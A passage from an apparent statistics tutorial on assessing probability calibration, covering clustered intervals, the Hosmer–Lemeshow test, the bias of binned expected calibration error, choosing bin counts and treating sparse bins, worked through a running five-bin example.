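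To account for clusters in a confidence interval, the analyst resamples whole clusters. If the data come from J hospitals, the analyst draws J hospitals with replacement and keeps every patient from each one, with the original prediction and outcome. A hospital drawn twice counts twice. The analyst then recomputes the curve, repeats the process many times, and takes percentiles of the results in each bin. With only a handful of hospitals, the interval is unreliable because there are too few clusters to estimate how much they vary.

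The consistency bars are harder to adjust for clustering. Drawing whole hospitals in the first step of Bröcker and Smith's method is not enough, because the second step generates each outcome independently, which removes the correlation within hospitals. To preserve it, the analyst would need a model of how outcomes vary together. It is usually simpler to compute a confidence interval by resampling clusters and check whether it includes the diagonal.

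Pooling data from different clusters can also hide miscalibration, and wider intervals don't fix this. A pooled curve can lie near the diagonal while the model overestimates risk in one hospital and underestimates it in another. Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, examined a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals. After they combined the smallest centres, leaving 14 clusters, the share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72% across clusters. They recommend fitting a smooth curve in each hospital and combining the curves by meta-analysis. This gives an average curve and a prediction interval, the range in which a new hospital's curve would probably fall. The interval is more useful than the average to a hospital deciding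 whether to adopt the model.

Correlation between successive cases raises a similar problem. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, studied forecasts of wind power, where one hour closely resembles the next. In their simulations, consistency bars that allowed for this correlation covered the deviations of reliable forecasts significantly better than bars that assumed independence. Their forecasts were full probability distributions, and they thought independence might be acceptable for yes-or-no events, because the cases in a bin may be scattered sparsely over the record. That is plausible for a 70% forecast issued a few times a month, but much less so for a 5% forecast issued every hour of a dry week.

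### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

A single test for all bins avoids the problem of inspecting many bars. In medicine and much of applied statistics, the standard one is the test that Hosmer and Lemeshow published in 1980. Write oₖ for the number of events in bin k and eₖ = nₖf̄ₖ for the number the model predicts. The statistic is

Σₖ (oₖ − eₖ)² / (nₖ f̄ₖ(1 − f̄ₖ)).

Each term is the squared gap divided by its variance under calibration, so a bin one standard error from the diagonal contributes 1. The usual version has ten equal-mass bins. For the five bins of the running example, the terms are

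0.54 + 0.63 + 0.26 + 0.59 + 5.00 ≈ 7.0.

More than two-thirds of the total comes from a bin with 2.5% of the cases.

To obtain a p-value, the analyst compares the total with a chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, give the standard reference distribution for G bins as a chi-square with G − 2 degrees of freedom, a choice based more on simulations than on theory. This distribution applies when the model is tested on the cases used to fit it. On new cases, as in the example, nothing has been fitted to the outcomes, so the degrees of freedom equal the number of bins. With five degrees of freedom, a total of 7.0 has a p-value of about 0.22, so the test gives no evidence of miscalibration.

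The chi-square approximation requires the expected numbers of events and non-events to be reasonably large in every bin. A common minimum is five, which *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026), a study of tests for monitoring credit-risk models, also adopts. In the last bin of the example, the model predicts 4.5 events and only 0.5 non-events. The binomial distribution there is lopsided and has only six possible values, so a normal curve approximates it poorly. The chi-square approximation gives a 2.5% probability that this bin's term is 5.0 or more, but the true probability under calibration is 8%.

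The chi-square approximation's error grows further into the tail. With two events instead of three, the last bin alone would contribute 13.9, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 11.1 for the whole statistic. A calibrated model would do at least this badly in that bin in about one sample in 117, but the chi-square approximation gives about one in 5,000. Where counts are this small, the credit-risk study recommends permutation tests or the bootstrap, which build the reference distribution by resampling. For calibration, Bröcker and Smith's simulated datasets can serve the same purpose. Computing the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic on each dataset shows how often it reaches the observed value.

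The result also depends on the grouping. Merging the top two bins of the example lowers the statistic from 7.0 to 1.4. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues count this instability among the main criticisms of the test.

### Detectable and important miscalibration

Since the gap is oₖ/nₖ − f̄ₖ, each term of the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic equals

nₖ × gap² / (f̄ₖ(1 − f̄ₖ)).

A real gap stays the same as the sample grows, but its term in the test statistic grows in proportion to the number of cases. The first bin of the example has a gap of −0.02 and contributes 0.54 with 100 cases. With 10,000 cases and the same gap, it would contribute 54, more than enough to reject calibration, although a doctor might not care whether a patient's risk is 6% or 8%.

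Kramer and Zimmerman measured this effect in *Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care* (2007). They simulated intensive-care patients whose risk of dying in hospital depended on 23 variables, and drew 1,000 datasets of each of three sizes. When predicted and observed mortality matched perfectly, dataset size did not affect the test. When they differed by the same 0.4% at every size, the test rejected calibration at the 5% level in 10% of the datasets with 5,000 patients, 34% of those with 10,000 and 100% of those with 50,000.

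A p-value depends on both the size of the miscalibration and the size of the sample. In the running example, a gap of 0.30 is too large to ignore if it is real, but five cases are too few to establish that it is. In the largest simulated datasets, the test was certain to detect a discrepancy that few doctors would act on. A small p-value shows that miscalibration is detectable, but its importance depends on the size of the gap and the decisions people base on the predictions.

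One early proposal was to use more groups in larger datasets, to keep the power of the test steady. Yu, Xu and Zhu (2017) found that this performed poorly for some models and did not work above 25,000 cases. Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020), in *Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models in large samples*, instead propose a measure of fit that doesn't depend on sample size. When a model is miscalibrated, the test statistic follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, whose noncentrality parameter is the amount by which miscalibration raises the statistic's average. This parameter grows in proportion to the number of cases, so Nattino and colleagues standardise it to remove that growth and supply a confidence interval for the standardised value. They also test whether the fit is acceptable for practical purposes rather than perfect, and illustrate the test on a model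 of infant deaths in more than 300,000 records.

This is a clear improvement for large samples, but the analyst still has to decide how much misfit is acceptable, and the new measure is harder to interpret than a gap in probability. Simultaneous bands allow a more direct check. If the whole band lies within, say, 0.02 of the diagonal, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that the model is never off by more than 0.02. A model then passes only if the data show that it is well calibrated, which a small sample can't do because its band is too wide. On a large set of predictions of low birth weight, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the Hosmer–Lemeshow test clearly rejected calibration, yet their band contained the diagonal everywhere and was narrow for predictions below 10%, the region that mattered most.

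### The power of calibration tests

In small and moderate samples, real miscalibration often goes undetected. Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared more than twenty tests on simulated datasets of 200 to 5,000 cases, with 10,000 repetitions per scenario. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected correct models about as often as it should, but it was less likely than several alternatives to detect a model that omitted a necessary curved term or interaction, especially when the fault was slight. The better tests included some that smooth the errors or standardise their sum without forming bins.

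They also tried the tests on a model of low birth weight that was fitted to 188 births and left out two interactions earlier researchers had found in the same data. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test missed the fault (p = 0.26), and so did the tests they recommend. A smoothed calibration curve waved around the diagonal and straightened when they added the interactions, which they took as proof that the wave was real. That inference is doubtful because, with 188 births, a flexible curve will wave somewhat for any model, and adding terms tends to straighten it on the data used for fitting.

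The number of bins also affects power. With K bins, the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic of a calibrated model on new cases has mean K and standard deviation about √(2K), so every extra bin adds noise. Suppose some miscalibration raises the mean by 10, regardless of the number of bins. A test at the 5% level would detect it about two-thirds of the time with 5 bins but only about a quarter of the time with 50. *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) reports the same tendency for chi-square tests in general. In its simulations, which used grids of 4 to 400 bins, fewer bins gave more power in almost every case.

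Too few bins, however, can hide the miscalibration altogether. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out the balance for models that predict a whole distribution for a continuous quantity. Let ε be the smallest calibration error the analyst wants to detect, and R the acceptable sum of the false-alarm rate and the worst-case miss rate. The largest number of bins that still meets the target is

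n²ε⁴ / (8z²), rounded down,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability R/2. Kipnis's example has 5,000 cases and an error that swings up and down fifty times across the scale, with ε ≈ 0.127 and R = 0.1. The formula allows 303 bins. A few dozen would average the swings away, and thousands would leave too few cases in each.

The formula does not apply directly to yes-or-no events, because the noise in a bin then depends on the predicted probability, but the trade-off is the same. The limit on the number of bins scales with the fourth power of ε, so small errors call for far fewer bins. Halving ε in Kipnis's example cuts the limit from 303 bins to 18. Classifiers are overconfident across a wide range of probabilities more often than they err in fifty alternating bands, which is rare. Five or ten bins are enough to show such broad overconfidence without wasting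 statistical power.

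## Why estimated calibration error is biased

The binned ECE of 0.044 in the running example estimates the true ECE, the population average of |μ(f) − f|. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes two sources of error in this estimate. Opposite errors within a bin can cancel, which makes the estimate too low. A finite sample makes each bin's averages noisy, which tends to make the estimate too high. For a well-calibrated model tested on a few hundred cases, the noise matters far more than the cancellation.

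### Coarse bins push the estimate down

Imagine an unlimited supply of cases, so that every bin's observed rate equals its true event rate and there is no noise. Write r(f) = μ(f) − f for the model's error at the prediction f, and wₖ for the share of the population in bin k. The binned ECE is then

Σₖ wₖ |E[r(f) | bin k]|.

By the triangle inequality, |a + b| is never larger than |a| + |b|, so the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Applying this within each bin gives

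Σₖ wₖ |E[r(f) | bin k]| ≤ Σₖ wₖ E[|r(f)| | bin k] = E|r(f)|,

and the right-hand side is the true ECE. The two sides are equal only if the model never errs in opposite directions within the same bin.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved the same result for other versions of the error, including the root-mean-square version, which squares the errors before averaging them. They also showed that, for any choice of bins, there is a population in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. For example, suppose a bin holds predictions near 0.5, and the event always follows half of them and never follows the other half. Every prediction is off by about 0.5, but the bin's event rate is 0.5 and its gap is zero.

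How much error binning hides depends on how wide the bins are relative to the swings in the error. In Kipnis's example, the error has fifty swings, so 50 equal-width bins would each cover exactly one full swing and the binned error would be zero. By his formula, the 303 bins he allows would preserve about 96% of the true error.

Real models are smoother than this, but the effect may still be sizeable. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated VGG16, a neural network that labels images, and measured its calibration on 25,000 ImageNet images. Its estimated calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 equal-mass bins and at least twice as high with finer bins. Such a rise may reflect noise as well as miscalibration that the wider bins hid, because finer bins hold fewer cases.

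### Sampling noise pushes the estimate up

If a perfectly calibrated bin has nₖ cases, all with the prediction p, its gap is zero on average, but in any one sample the observed rate will be a little too high or too low. The ECE uses the absolute gap, so a chance excess of events in one bin and a chance shortage in another both add to the total instead of offsetting each other.

The size of this effect follows from the standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/nₖ). If the gap is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, its average absolute value is

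2 ∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2s²) / (s√(2π)) dx = s√(2/π),

or about 0.8 standard errors. Substituting for s gives

expected absolute gap ≈ √(2p(1 − p)/(πnₖ)).

The next table sets this quantity beside the gaps in the running example.

| Bin | Cases | Observed absolute gap | Average absolute gap if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.022 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.073 |
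| 0.6–0.8 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.093 |
| 0.8–1 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.107 |

Weighting the last column by each bin's share of the cases gives

0.5 × 0.022 + 0.25 × 0.050 + 0.15 × 0.073 + 0.075 × 0.093 + 0.025 × 0.107 ≈ 0.044.

So a perfectly calibrated model with these predictions would have an average binned ECE of 0.044, the same value the analyst observed. The normal approximation is rough for the last bin, where it gives 0.107 instead of the binomial distribution's 0.118, but that bin holds only 2.5% of the cases, so the total is still 0.044. A calibrated model's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.016 across samples, so even a score of 0.07 would not be surprising.

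With K equal-mass bins, each bin holds n/K of the n cases, and the expected score of a calibrated model becomes

√(2/π) × √(K/n) × the average of √(p(1 − p)).

Quadrupling the number of bins doubles this score, and quadrupling the number of cases halves it. If the analyst cut each of the five bins in half, a calibrated model would average about 0.062 on the same 200 cases. With a separate bin for every case, it would average about 0.28. With 20,000 cases in the original five bins, it would average 0.0044.

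More data therefore help only if the number of cases per bin grows. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, proved this for a version of the ECE that weights each bin by its width. If the bins keep narrowing as the sample grows, but the number of cases per bin stays bounded over some range of predictions, the expected score of a perfectly calibrated model stays above a fixed positive number, which they call a noise floor, however large the sample.

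The upward bias is largest for calibrated models and shrinks as the true calibration error grows. If a bin's true gap is twice its standard error, noise seldom reverses the gap's sign, so it increases the gap's size about as often as it reduces it. The average absolute gap is then too large by less than 2% of a standard error, compared with 80% for a calibrated bin. Noise therefore raises the estimated error of well-calibrated models while hardly changing that of poorly calibrated ones, which makes the difference between them look smaller.

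### Measuring the bias by simulation

The true ECE is unknown on real data, so nobody can check an estimate against it. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) instead used simulated data that resembled the output of real models. They took ten image classifiers, covering four network architectures and three image datasets, and fitted two curves to each: a smooth distribution of its confidence scores and a smooth curve of its accuracy at each confidence level. These two curves determine the true error exactly. They then drew many artificial datasets from the curves, estimated the error on each, and subtracted the true error from the average estimate to get the bias. They used the root-mean-square version of the error.

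One demonstration simulated a perfectly calibrated model with realistic confidence scores taken from a network called ResNet-110. It computed the binned ECE with 15 equal-width bins on each of a million simulated datasets of 200 cases. The true error was zero, but the estimates were systematically large.

The bias also depends on how the predictions are distributed, so an analyst can't remove it with a standard correction for sample size. With 200 cases, an estimate of 12% corresponded to a true error of 5% under one distribution and 8% under another. With 5,000 cases, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated model could still be 2 percentage points too high.

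Equal-mass bins consistently gave less bias than equal-width bins. Image classifiers are highly confident on most images, so equal-width bins put most cases in the top bin and leave a few bins below it with too few cases to estimate their rates well. The advantage was smaller for the ImageNet models, whose confidence scores were less skewed.

Analysts often adjust a model's probabilities with whichever recalibration method gives the lowest ECE, so a biased estimate can lead them to choose the wrong method. Roelofs and colleagues compared histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the observed rate in its bin; temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant; and isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never decreases. For each of the ten classifiers, they identified the best method from smooth curves fitted to the data. Choosing by lowest binned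 ECE gave the same method for only three of the ten.

### Subtracting the noise

One remedy works on squared gaps, for which the noise has a simple form. If δ is the true gap in a bin, the expected squared gap is

δ² + p(1 − p)/nₖ,

where p is now the bin's true event rate. The second term is the variance of the observed rate. An unbiased estimate of it is ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)/(nₖ − 1), so the analyst subtracts this quantity from each squared gap before averaging:

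Σₖ (nₖ/n) [(ȳₖ − f̄ₖ)² − ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)/(nₖ − 1)].

Kumar and colleagues took this correction from work published by meteorologists in 2012. They proved that it reduces the number of cases needed to estimate the squared error of a model that outputs K distinct probabilities. Without the correction, each bin adds a bias of about 1/n, for a total of about K/n, so the required number of cases grows in proportion to K. The correction slows this growth to √K, because the remaining errors in different bins tend to cancel. Increasing K from 10 to 1,000 then requires roughly ten times as many cases instead of a hundred times as many.

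In the running example, the weighted average of the squared gaps is 0.0040 and the correction is 0.0050, which leaves −0.0010. A squared error can't be negative, so the analyst should report zero, meaning that the data show no detectable miscalibration. The analyst should replace a negative value with zero only after adding up the bins. Four of the five bins have negative corrected values, and setting each to zero separately would leave 0.00075 from the top bin, which restores part of the bias.

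The correction needs at least two cases in every bin, doesn't account for opposite errors that cancel within a bin, and doesn't carry over exactly to the absolute gaps in the usual ECE. Kumar and colleagues offer an adjustment for the usual ECE that worked well in their experiments, but they had no proof for it.

### Choosing the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the sample size. Their method, the monotonic sweep, chooses this number from the data. They recommend using it with equal-mass bins. The analyst starts with two bins and adds one at a time, recomputing the observed rates at each step. When the observed rate falls from one bin to the next, the analyst goes back to the previous number of bins and uses it to compute the error. In the running example, the observed rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60 at the top, so five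 equal-width bins would be too many under this rule.

The rule assumes that the true event rate never falls as the prediction rises, so any fall in the observed rates must be noise. This assumption is plausible for most classifiers, and Roelofs and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect it to hold for models trained in the usual way. But if the true event rate does fall somewhere, the sweep tends to stop early and hide the fall inside a wide bin.

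In the comparison of recalibration methods, the sweep picked the right method for seven of the ten classifiers, including all three for which binned ECE did. This result is encouraging but modest, because ten classifiers are few and the fitted curves used to decide which method was right were all monotonic, which may have favoured the sweep. For perfectly calibrated models, the sweep chose too many bins and was more biased than the subtraction method. Researchers still use the sweep, and *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its calibration measurements.

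A simpler rule sets the number of bins in proportion to the cube root of the number of cases. This follows from balancing the two biases. Suppose the model's error r(f) changes by at most L for each unit of f. Within an equal-width bin of width 1/K, it can change by at most L/K, so concealment can lower the estimate by at most L/K. Noise raises it by an amount proportional to √(K/n). The two are of similar size when

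1/K ≈ √(K/n), which gives K ≈ n^(1/3).

The cube-root option in scikit-learn follows this rule and gives 10 bins for 1,000 cases and 20 for 8,000. The remaining bias shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

The cube root is best treated as an upper guide to the number of bins, because L/K is a worst case. If the calibration curve crosses the diagonal only once, only one bin can contain opposite errors, so fewer bins are enough. A perfectly calibrated model has no calibration errors to cancel out, so extra bins only add noise. In one simulation of such a model by Roelofs and colleagues, the best number of bins was four or fewer.

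### A simulated baseline

The analyst can also leave the ECE as it is and calculate what a calibrated model would score on average. This baseline is the mean binned ECE across Bröcker and Smith's simulated datasets, using the same bins as for the real data. In the running example, the baseline is about 0.044 and the observed ECE is 0.044, so reporting both shows readers that the observed score is not evidence of miscalibration.

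Subtracting the baseline from the observed score overcorrects for a miscalibrated model. The baseline is the bias of a model with no real error, and the bias shrinks as the real error grows. If a model's true gaps are all twice their standard errors, its score has almost no upward bias, and subtracting the baseline would remove about 40% of its real error. Reports should therefore show the observed score and the baseline side by side.

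### Fitting the calibration function on separate data

The noise does so much damage because binned ECE uses each outcome twice, once to estimate the event rate in a bin and again to measure the distance from that rate to the predictions. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, separate the two steps. Their method splits the cases into five parts and works as follows for each part:

1. fit an estimate g of the calibration function on the other four parts;
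2. for each case in the part left out, check whether g(f) lies above or below the prediction f;
3. score the case as y − f if g(f) is above, and as f − y if it is below.

The estimated ECE is the average of all the scores. Suppose the model predicts 0.7 for a group of cases whose true event rate is 0.6. If g is 0.65 for this group, each case's score is 0.7 − y, and the average is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, the true error. If g is 0.3, the average is still 0.1, because g affects the score only through whether it is above or below 0.7. If g is 0.75, each score becomes y − 0.7, and the average is −0.1.

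A mistake in g can therefore only lower the expected score, so on average the method never overestimates the true ECE. Its downward bias comes entirely from predictions where g falls on the wrong side, and each contributes in proportion to the model's true error there. The bias is fairly small because g is more likely to be on the wrong side where the model is nearly calibrated, and a mistake there lowers the estimate only slightly. If the analyst measures squared errors instead, g has to be accurate as well as on the right side, and the estimates fall much further below the true value.

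Berta and colleagues tested the method on 176 binary classifiers. For each classifier, they fitted a calibration curve to real outcomes, treated that curve as the truth, and drew new outcomes from it, so they knew the true ECE. The median true ECE was only 0.012. Most methods that fitted the curve and measured the error on the same cases overestimated the ECE in 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets. The versions that used separate data for the two steps overestimated it in only 13% to 34%, and the recommended version typically recovered 84% of the true error.

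For the usual ECE of a yes-or-no event, however, the recommended version was no more accurate overall than ordinary binned ECE with 15 equal-mass bins. Their errors were similar in size but opposite in direction. V-ECE is the better choice when an analyst wants to avoid labeling a calibrated model as miscalibrated. Its advantage in accuracy was much clearer for models with more than two classes.

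### Bias that no method can remove

Berta and colleagues also give a short proof that no method can estimate the usual ECE without bias. Take a model that always predicts 0.5, and let θ be the true event rate, so that the true ECE is |θ − 0.5|. The probability of any sequence of n outcomes is a product of θs and (1 − θ)s, so the average value of any estimate over all possible sequences is a polynomial in θ. A polynomial is smooth, so it can't match |θ − 0.5|, which has a corner at 0.5, for every θ. Any estimate is therefore biased for some values of θ, however large the sample.

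That example has a single prediction, and its bias disappears as the sample grows. When predictions vary continuously, a larger sample does not guarantee a small bias. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, consider any model whose predictions can take every value in some interval around c. They state that for every method of estimating the squared calibration error and every sample size, there is a population in which the average estimate is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2. For predictions around 0.5, this bound is 0.125.

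The analyst never sees two outcomes at the same prediction. Suppose half the cases with predictions near 0.5 have the event. The model may be calibrated, or the true rate may jump between 0 and 1 in a pattern too fine to detect in the sample. The squared calibration error is zero if the model is calibrated and about 0.25 if the rate jumps, but the data look the same. Every useful estimate of calibration error therefore assumes that the calibration function is reasonably smooth, and choosing a bin width is one way to make that assumption.

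Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure that needs no bins. The analyst sorts the cases by prediction, multiplies each case's difference y − f by that of the next case, then sums the products and divides by n. Neighbouring cases have nearly the same prediction, so a real calibration error tends to give both differences the same sign, while independent noise averages out. The expected result never exceeds the true squared calibration error and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which r(f) rises and falls across the scale. For a smooth curve and 1,000 cases, the shortfall in squared error is at most a few thousandths.

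### Pooling small groups

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested how language models perform as content moderators, having them decide whether to flag each item as unsafe in seven sets of about 200 items. ECE estimates are biased upward in sets this small, so Hu pooled the roughly 1,400 items and used the pooled ECE as the main measure.

Pooling reduces noise, but like a wide bin, it can also hide real errors. Hu reports both the pooled ECE and the ECE of each set, which allows the two effects to be compared. For five of the six general-purpose models, the pooled ECE was only 0.002 to 0.005 below the average over the seven sets. These models were all clearly overconfident, so noise should add little to their scores. For the sixth, OLMo-2-7B, the pooled ECE was 0.127 and the average was 0.172, with an ECE of 0.446 on one set and 0.039 on another. Most likely, OLMo was overconfident on some sets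 and underconfident on others, and these errors partly cancelled when pooled. Someone planning to use OLMo on one kind of content would need the ECE for that set, along with a baseline for 200 items.

### When two ECE values can be compared

Comparing two models' estimated calibration errors is fair only if the bias is about the same for both. The models should therefore be tested on the same cases, with the same definition of the event and the same rule for forming bins. If two perfectly calibrated models made predictions like those in the running example, but one were tested on 200 cases and the other on 20,000, their estimated errors would average 0.044 and 0.0044, and the second model would wrongly appear ten times better calibrated.

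Even on the same cases, the bias depends on the predictions. With 200 cases in five equal-mass bins, a calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.063 if its predictions are all close to 0.5, but about 0.028 if they are all close to 0.05. Each model needs its own baseline, the ECE expected if it were calibrated. When both models score near their baselines, a difference in ECE is little evidence that one is better calibrated.

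When the scores are well above the baselines, ordinary sampling variation is the main concern. In Hu's pooled results, the 95% intervals for ECE were 0.105 to 0.153 for OLMo and 0.343 to 0.395 for Llama-3.1-8B, so there is little doubt that OLMo was better calibrated overall. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B scored 0.195 and 0.197, with almost identical intervals, so their order doesn't show which was better calibrated. Resampling the cases and examining the difference between the two models' scores on each resample is better still, because both models are tested on the same hard cases.

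A biased score can still rank models correctly if the bias is similar for all of them. In Berta and colleagues' tests on yes-or-no events, the methods that fitted and measured on the same cases mostly overestimated the error, but they ranked the eight models for each dataset by their usual ECE more accurately than V-ECE did.

Comparing ECE before and after recalibration can understate the improvement, because the recalibrated model's ECE is often close to what a perfectly calibrated model would get from sampling noise alone. Hu fitted a temperature for Mistral-7B on half the items, which reduced its ECE on the other half from 0.198 to 0.035. A perfectly calibrated model would score roughly 0.03 with about 700 items, so most of the remaining error may be noise, and the true improvement may be larger than the reported factor of six.

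The Brier score avoids the bias in this case because it is a plain average over cases, so noise doesn't inflate it. If the recalibration changes the probabilities of a yes-or-no event without changing their order or creating ties, the refinement part of the score stays the same. The expected fall in the Brier score on new cases then equals the fall in the true squared calibration error, so the analyst can estimate that fall without bins.

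## How many cases a bin needs

The five cases in the last bin of the running example supply the whole maximum calibration error and more than two-thirds of the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic. Many analysts guard against such bins with a minimum bin count. They decide, for example, that a bin with fewer than 10 or 30 cases is too small to plot. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. the observed rate in a bin with few cases is noisy;
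2. a noisy point misleads people who read the curve;
3. the analyst should therefore leave the point out.

A rate based on few cases is noisy, but its standard error depends on the probability as well as the count. In the running example, the standard error is 0.134 for the bin above 0.8, which has five cases at 0.90, and 0.117 for its neighbour, which has fifteen cases at 0.71. A minimum of 10 cases per bin would remove the first bin and keep the second, although their rates are almost equally noisy.

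A noisy point is less likely to mislead if the analyst plots an interval with it. If the bin above 0.8 has three events in five cases, a dot at 0.60 with no interval suggests that the model is badly overconfident there. Adding the interval, which runs from 0.23 to 0.88, shows that five cases are too few to tell. Small bins are a more serious problem for numbers that usually appear without an interval, such as the maximum calibration error. They are also a serious problem for histogram binning, which would use these five cases to predict 0.60 for every future case the model scores above 0.8.

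Even if a point would mislead, the analyst doesn't have to leave it out, and could instead widen the bin, draw the uncertainty or label the point. Leaving it out can mislead too, because readers who see a curve stop at 0.71, close to the diagonal, may think the model never predicts more than that. The argument does support a standard of precision, so that nobody takes a rate to be more exact than it is. A minimum count is a rough way to set that standard.

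### From a target precision to a count

Suppose the analyst wants the observed rate to fall within d of the bin's true event rate in 95% of samples. Under the normal approximation this requires

1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) ≤ d,

and solving for n gives

n ≥ p(1 − p)(1.96/d)².

At p = 0.5, where the noise is greatest, a bin needs about 96 cases for a precision of ±0.10 and about 384 for ±0.05. A minimum of 10 cases gives a precision of ±0.31, and a minimum of 30 gives ±0.18. The next table applies the formula to the running example, with each bin's mean prediction as p.

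| Bin | Cases | Precision | Cases needed for ±0.10 | Cases needed for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 100 | ±0.05 | 29 | 114 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 50 | ±0.12 | 76 | 303 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 30 | ±0.18 | 96 | 384 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 15 | ±0.23 | 80 | 317 |
| 0.8–1 | 5 | ±0.26 | 35 | 139 |

Only the first bin reaches ±0.10, so enforcing that standard strictly would mean removing four of the five points. The bin with the fewest predictions also determines how large the whole dataset must be. Only 2.5% of this model's predictions lie above 0.8, so collecting 35 of them would take about 1,400 cases.

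The margin d should depend on the decision people will make with the predictions. If doctors treat patients above a risk of 20% and would not mind treating someone whose risk is really 15%, a margin of 0.05 is enough near that threshold and requires about 246 cases. A wider margin may be enough away from that threshold.

With 96 cases at p = 0.5, the margin is ±0.10, but a true gap of 0.10 puts the point outside its 95% consistency bar only about half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the gap as to enlarge it. Detecting the gap 80% of the time takes about 196 cases. Correlated outcomes raise the count further. In the earlier hospital example, clustering multiplied the variance by 3.85, so a margin of ±0.10 would take about 370 cases instead of 96. The formula is also rough near 0 and 1, where the analyst has to count events as well as cases.

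So far the calculation has covered one bin at a time, with edges fixed in advance. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, proved guarantees for equal-mass bins when the same data set the edges and supply the observed rates. A bound of this kind holds for any continuous distribution of predictions, provided that the cases are independent. Write B for the number of bins and m for the number of cases per bin, rounded down. With probability at least 1 − δ, every bin's observed rate lies within

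√(ln(2B/δ) / (2(m − 1))) + 1/m

of its true event rate. For 100 cases in each of 10 bins, and δ = 0.05, this comes to

√(5.99/198) + 0.01 ≈ 0.18.

A thousand cases therefore guarantee only about ±0.18 for all ten bins at once, although each bin taken alone has a precision of ±0.10 or better. Part of the difference comes from covering ten bins together. The simple correction for this gives each bin a 99.5% interval, which widens ±0.10 to ±0.14. The rest comes mostly from replacing the normal approximation with an inequality that holds in the worst case. For ±0.10 in all ten bins at once, this worst-case bound requires 321 cases per bin, while the corrected normal approximation requires about 197. For planning, 197 is usually realistic, with 321 as a safe upper limit.

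### Four ways to treat a sparse bin

Suppose the analyst of the running example sets a minimum of 10 cases, so that only the last bin falls short. The analyst can drop the bin, merge it with its neighbour, show it with a wide interval, or mark that part of the scale as unsupported. The model and the data stay the same, but the reported figures do not:

| Treatment | Binned ECE | Largest gap | Information about predictions above 0.8 |
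|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0.037 | 0.09 | none |
| Merge | 0.030 | 0.05 | an average over everything from 0.6 to 1 |
| Show with interval | 0.044 | 0.30 | 3 events in 5 cases, interval 0.23–0.88 |
| Mark as unsupported | 0.044 | 0.30, flagged | 5 cases, too few to judge |

Dropping the bin leaves 195 cases, whose differences between predicted and observed events total 7.25, giving an ECE of 7.25/195, or 0.037. The largest gap falls from 0.30 to 0.09. The improvement in ECE is mostly illusory, since a perfectly calibrated model's average ECE would also fall without the noisy bin, from about 0.044 to 0.042. An analyst who drops a bin should also recompute this baseline.

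Merging the top two bins makes the model look even better because, as shown earlier, their errors nearly cancel. The merged point has a gap of only 0.0075, but its Wilson interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89. We can't tell from the data whether the model is right at both 0.7 and 0.9 or wrong in opposite directions at each. Merging is harmless when people would make the same decision throughout the merged range. If doctors treat only patients with predictions above 0.8, merging hides errors that could affect who gets treated.

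Showing the point preserves the most information, provided that the interval suits small counts, as the Clopper–Pearson interval does. The Wald interval is a poor choice because it can have zero width, which happens mostly in sparse bins.

Marking the range as unsupported works better when several models share one plot and wide intervals would hide the curves. The analyst can break the line at 0.8, shade the region beyond it and print the count there. Publishing the numbers for the shaded region (3 events in 5 cases, with a mean prediction of 0.90) is worthwhile because someone with another small dataset can add theirs, which they couldn't do if the bin were dropped.

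For a single model, showing the point with an exact interval and its count is usually the best choice.

### Dropping is selective

When most cases are low-risk, the bins that fall below a minimum count are usually those for high predictions, because the model makes few of them. These predictions are often the ones that lead to surgery, an evacuation or an arrest. In the running example, the dropped bin holds 2.5% of the cases and 6% of the events, but it includes every prediction above 0.8.

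The top of the scale is also where overfitted models tend to go wrong. In the coronary artery example, the slope alone made a prediction of 0.9 too high by 0.10, and a prediction of 0.7 too high by only 0.07. A minimum that removes the top bins therefore makes overfitted models in particular look better calibrated than they are. It can also distort a comparison between two models tested on the same cases, because it may remove different parts of their curves.

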